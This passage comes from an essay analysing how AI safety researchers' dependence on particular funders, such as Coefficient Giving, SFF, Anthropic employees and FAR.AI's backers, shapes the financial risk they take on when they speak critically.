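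**The policy advocate** can't turn to AI Forge, which funds only university research, so her next funder would probably also be a private donor. The 10% estimate for Anthropic's employees assumes that she criticises Anthropic, and there is no record to check it against because most of their money hasn't arrived. If she criticises other companies, p could easily be below 5%, which would make her safer with Anthropic's employees than with Coefficient Giving.

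Anthropic's employees probably wouldn't fund a researcher who wants to halt AI development altogether. SFF is a better guess, because its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. SFF withdrew one of roughly 115 recommendations in its 2026 main round, but most of the other grantees had probably said nothing that might have provoked a withdrawal. The rule against inflaming public debate also matters most to campaigners.

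An advocate who works with conservatives may have no Good Ventures grant to lose, because Good Ventures limits its funding of right-of-centre work. Her s and her expected loss are then both zero, so the formula makes her look perfectly safe, although her politics may already have cost her the money and almost any other donor would be better for her.

**The theorist** lives on one grant, so s is 100%. She needs little money, but grants from small funds are hard to win. One fund for research on corrigibility (getting AI systems to accept correction) supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Another, grantmaking.ai, supported 33 of 581, with grants averaging about $30,000. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but closed in August 2026, and its successor started with about $0.9 million. An r of 40% may therefore be too high.

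A job at an AI company would put her under less pressure than her grant only if p were below 12%. Evan Hubinger's blunt statements about extinction suggest that p is low for general warnings about AI. Timnit Gebru's exit from Google suggests that p is much higher for papers about the employer's own products. But a company might not want a theorist, or might hire her for other work, and then she would have to change her subject to keep her income.

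If nobody hires an AI safety researcher to do safety work, she could take an unrelated job and do theory at weekends. No funder could punish her, so her expected loss from speaking out would be zero, but she would get much less research done. The expected-loss formula doesn't count that lost research, so it can't show whether a grant is worth having.

### What FAR.AI's five funders are worth

Few organisations depend on a single funder as completely as the theorist does. FAR.AI's five principal supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, having several funders lets it stay independent and survive changes in funding.

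FAR.AI didn't publish what each funder gave, but the funders' budgets limit how much each could have given. SFF's share was about 3%. Schmidt Sciences spent $10 million on AI safety that year, and its average grant was about $370,000. The AI Safety Fund has had little more than $10 million for all its grantees since 2023. Unless FAR.AI received a very large part of those two budgets, most of its money came from Coefficient Giving and CSET.

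If Coefficient Giving supplied 80% of FAR.AI's funding and other funders would replace a quarter of that, FAR.AI's expected loss from offending it would be 3%, the same as the advocate's. If it supplied half and others would replace 40%, the loss would be 1.5%. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Having four other funders probably raises the share that others would replace, because they have already examined FAR.AI's work and could decide quickly whether to give more. But one of them, the AI Safety Fund, may soon have no money left to grant.

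### When new money arrives

New donors can protect a researcher even if she never takes their money, because she could turn to them if she lost her current funding. If the advocate could replace 60% of a lost grant instead of 25%, her expected loss from offending Coefficient Giving would fall from 3% to 1.6%.

This works only if the new donors choose grants independently. Coefficient Giving invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to work with it, and many newly rich AI employees have no time to study grants. If they follow its advice, an advocate who has offended its staff won't be able to get the new money either, and her r will hardly change. An advocate who has offended only Moskovitz would do better, since the staff could recommend her to another donor.

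Having many donors also protects a critic less if they all own shares in the same company. Suppose an evaluator gets 4% of her income from each of 20 Anthropic employees. Losing one of them would barely matter, but a report that damaged Anthropic could upset all 20 at once, putting 80% of her income at risk much as if it came from a single donor. Their donations would still protect her well if she criticised Coefficient Giving, the government or OpenAI.
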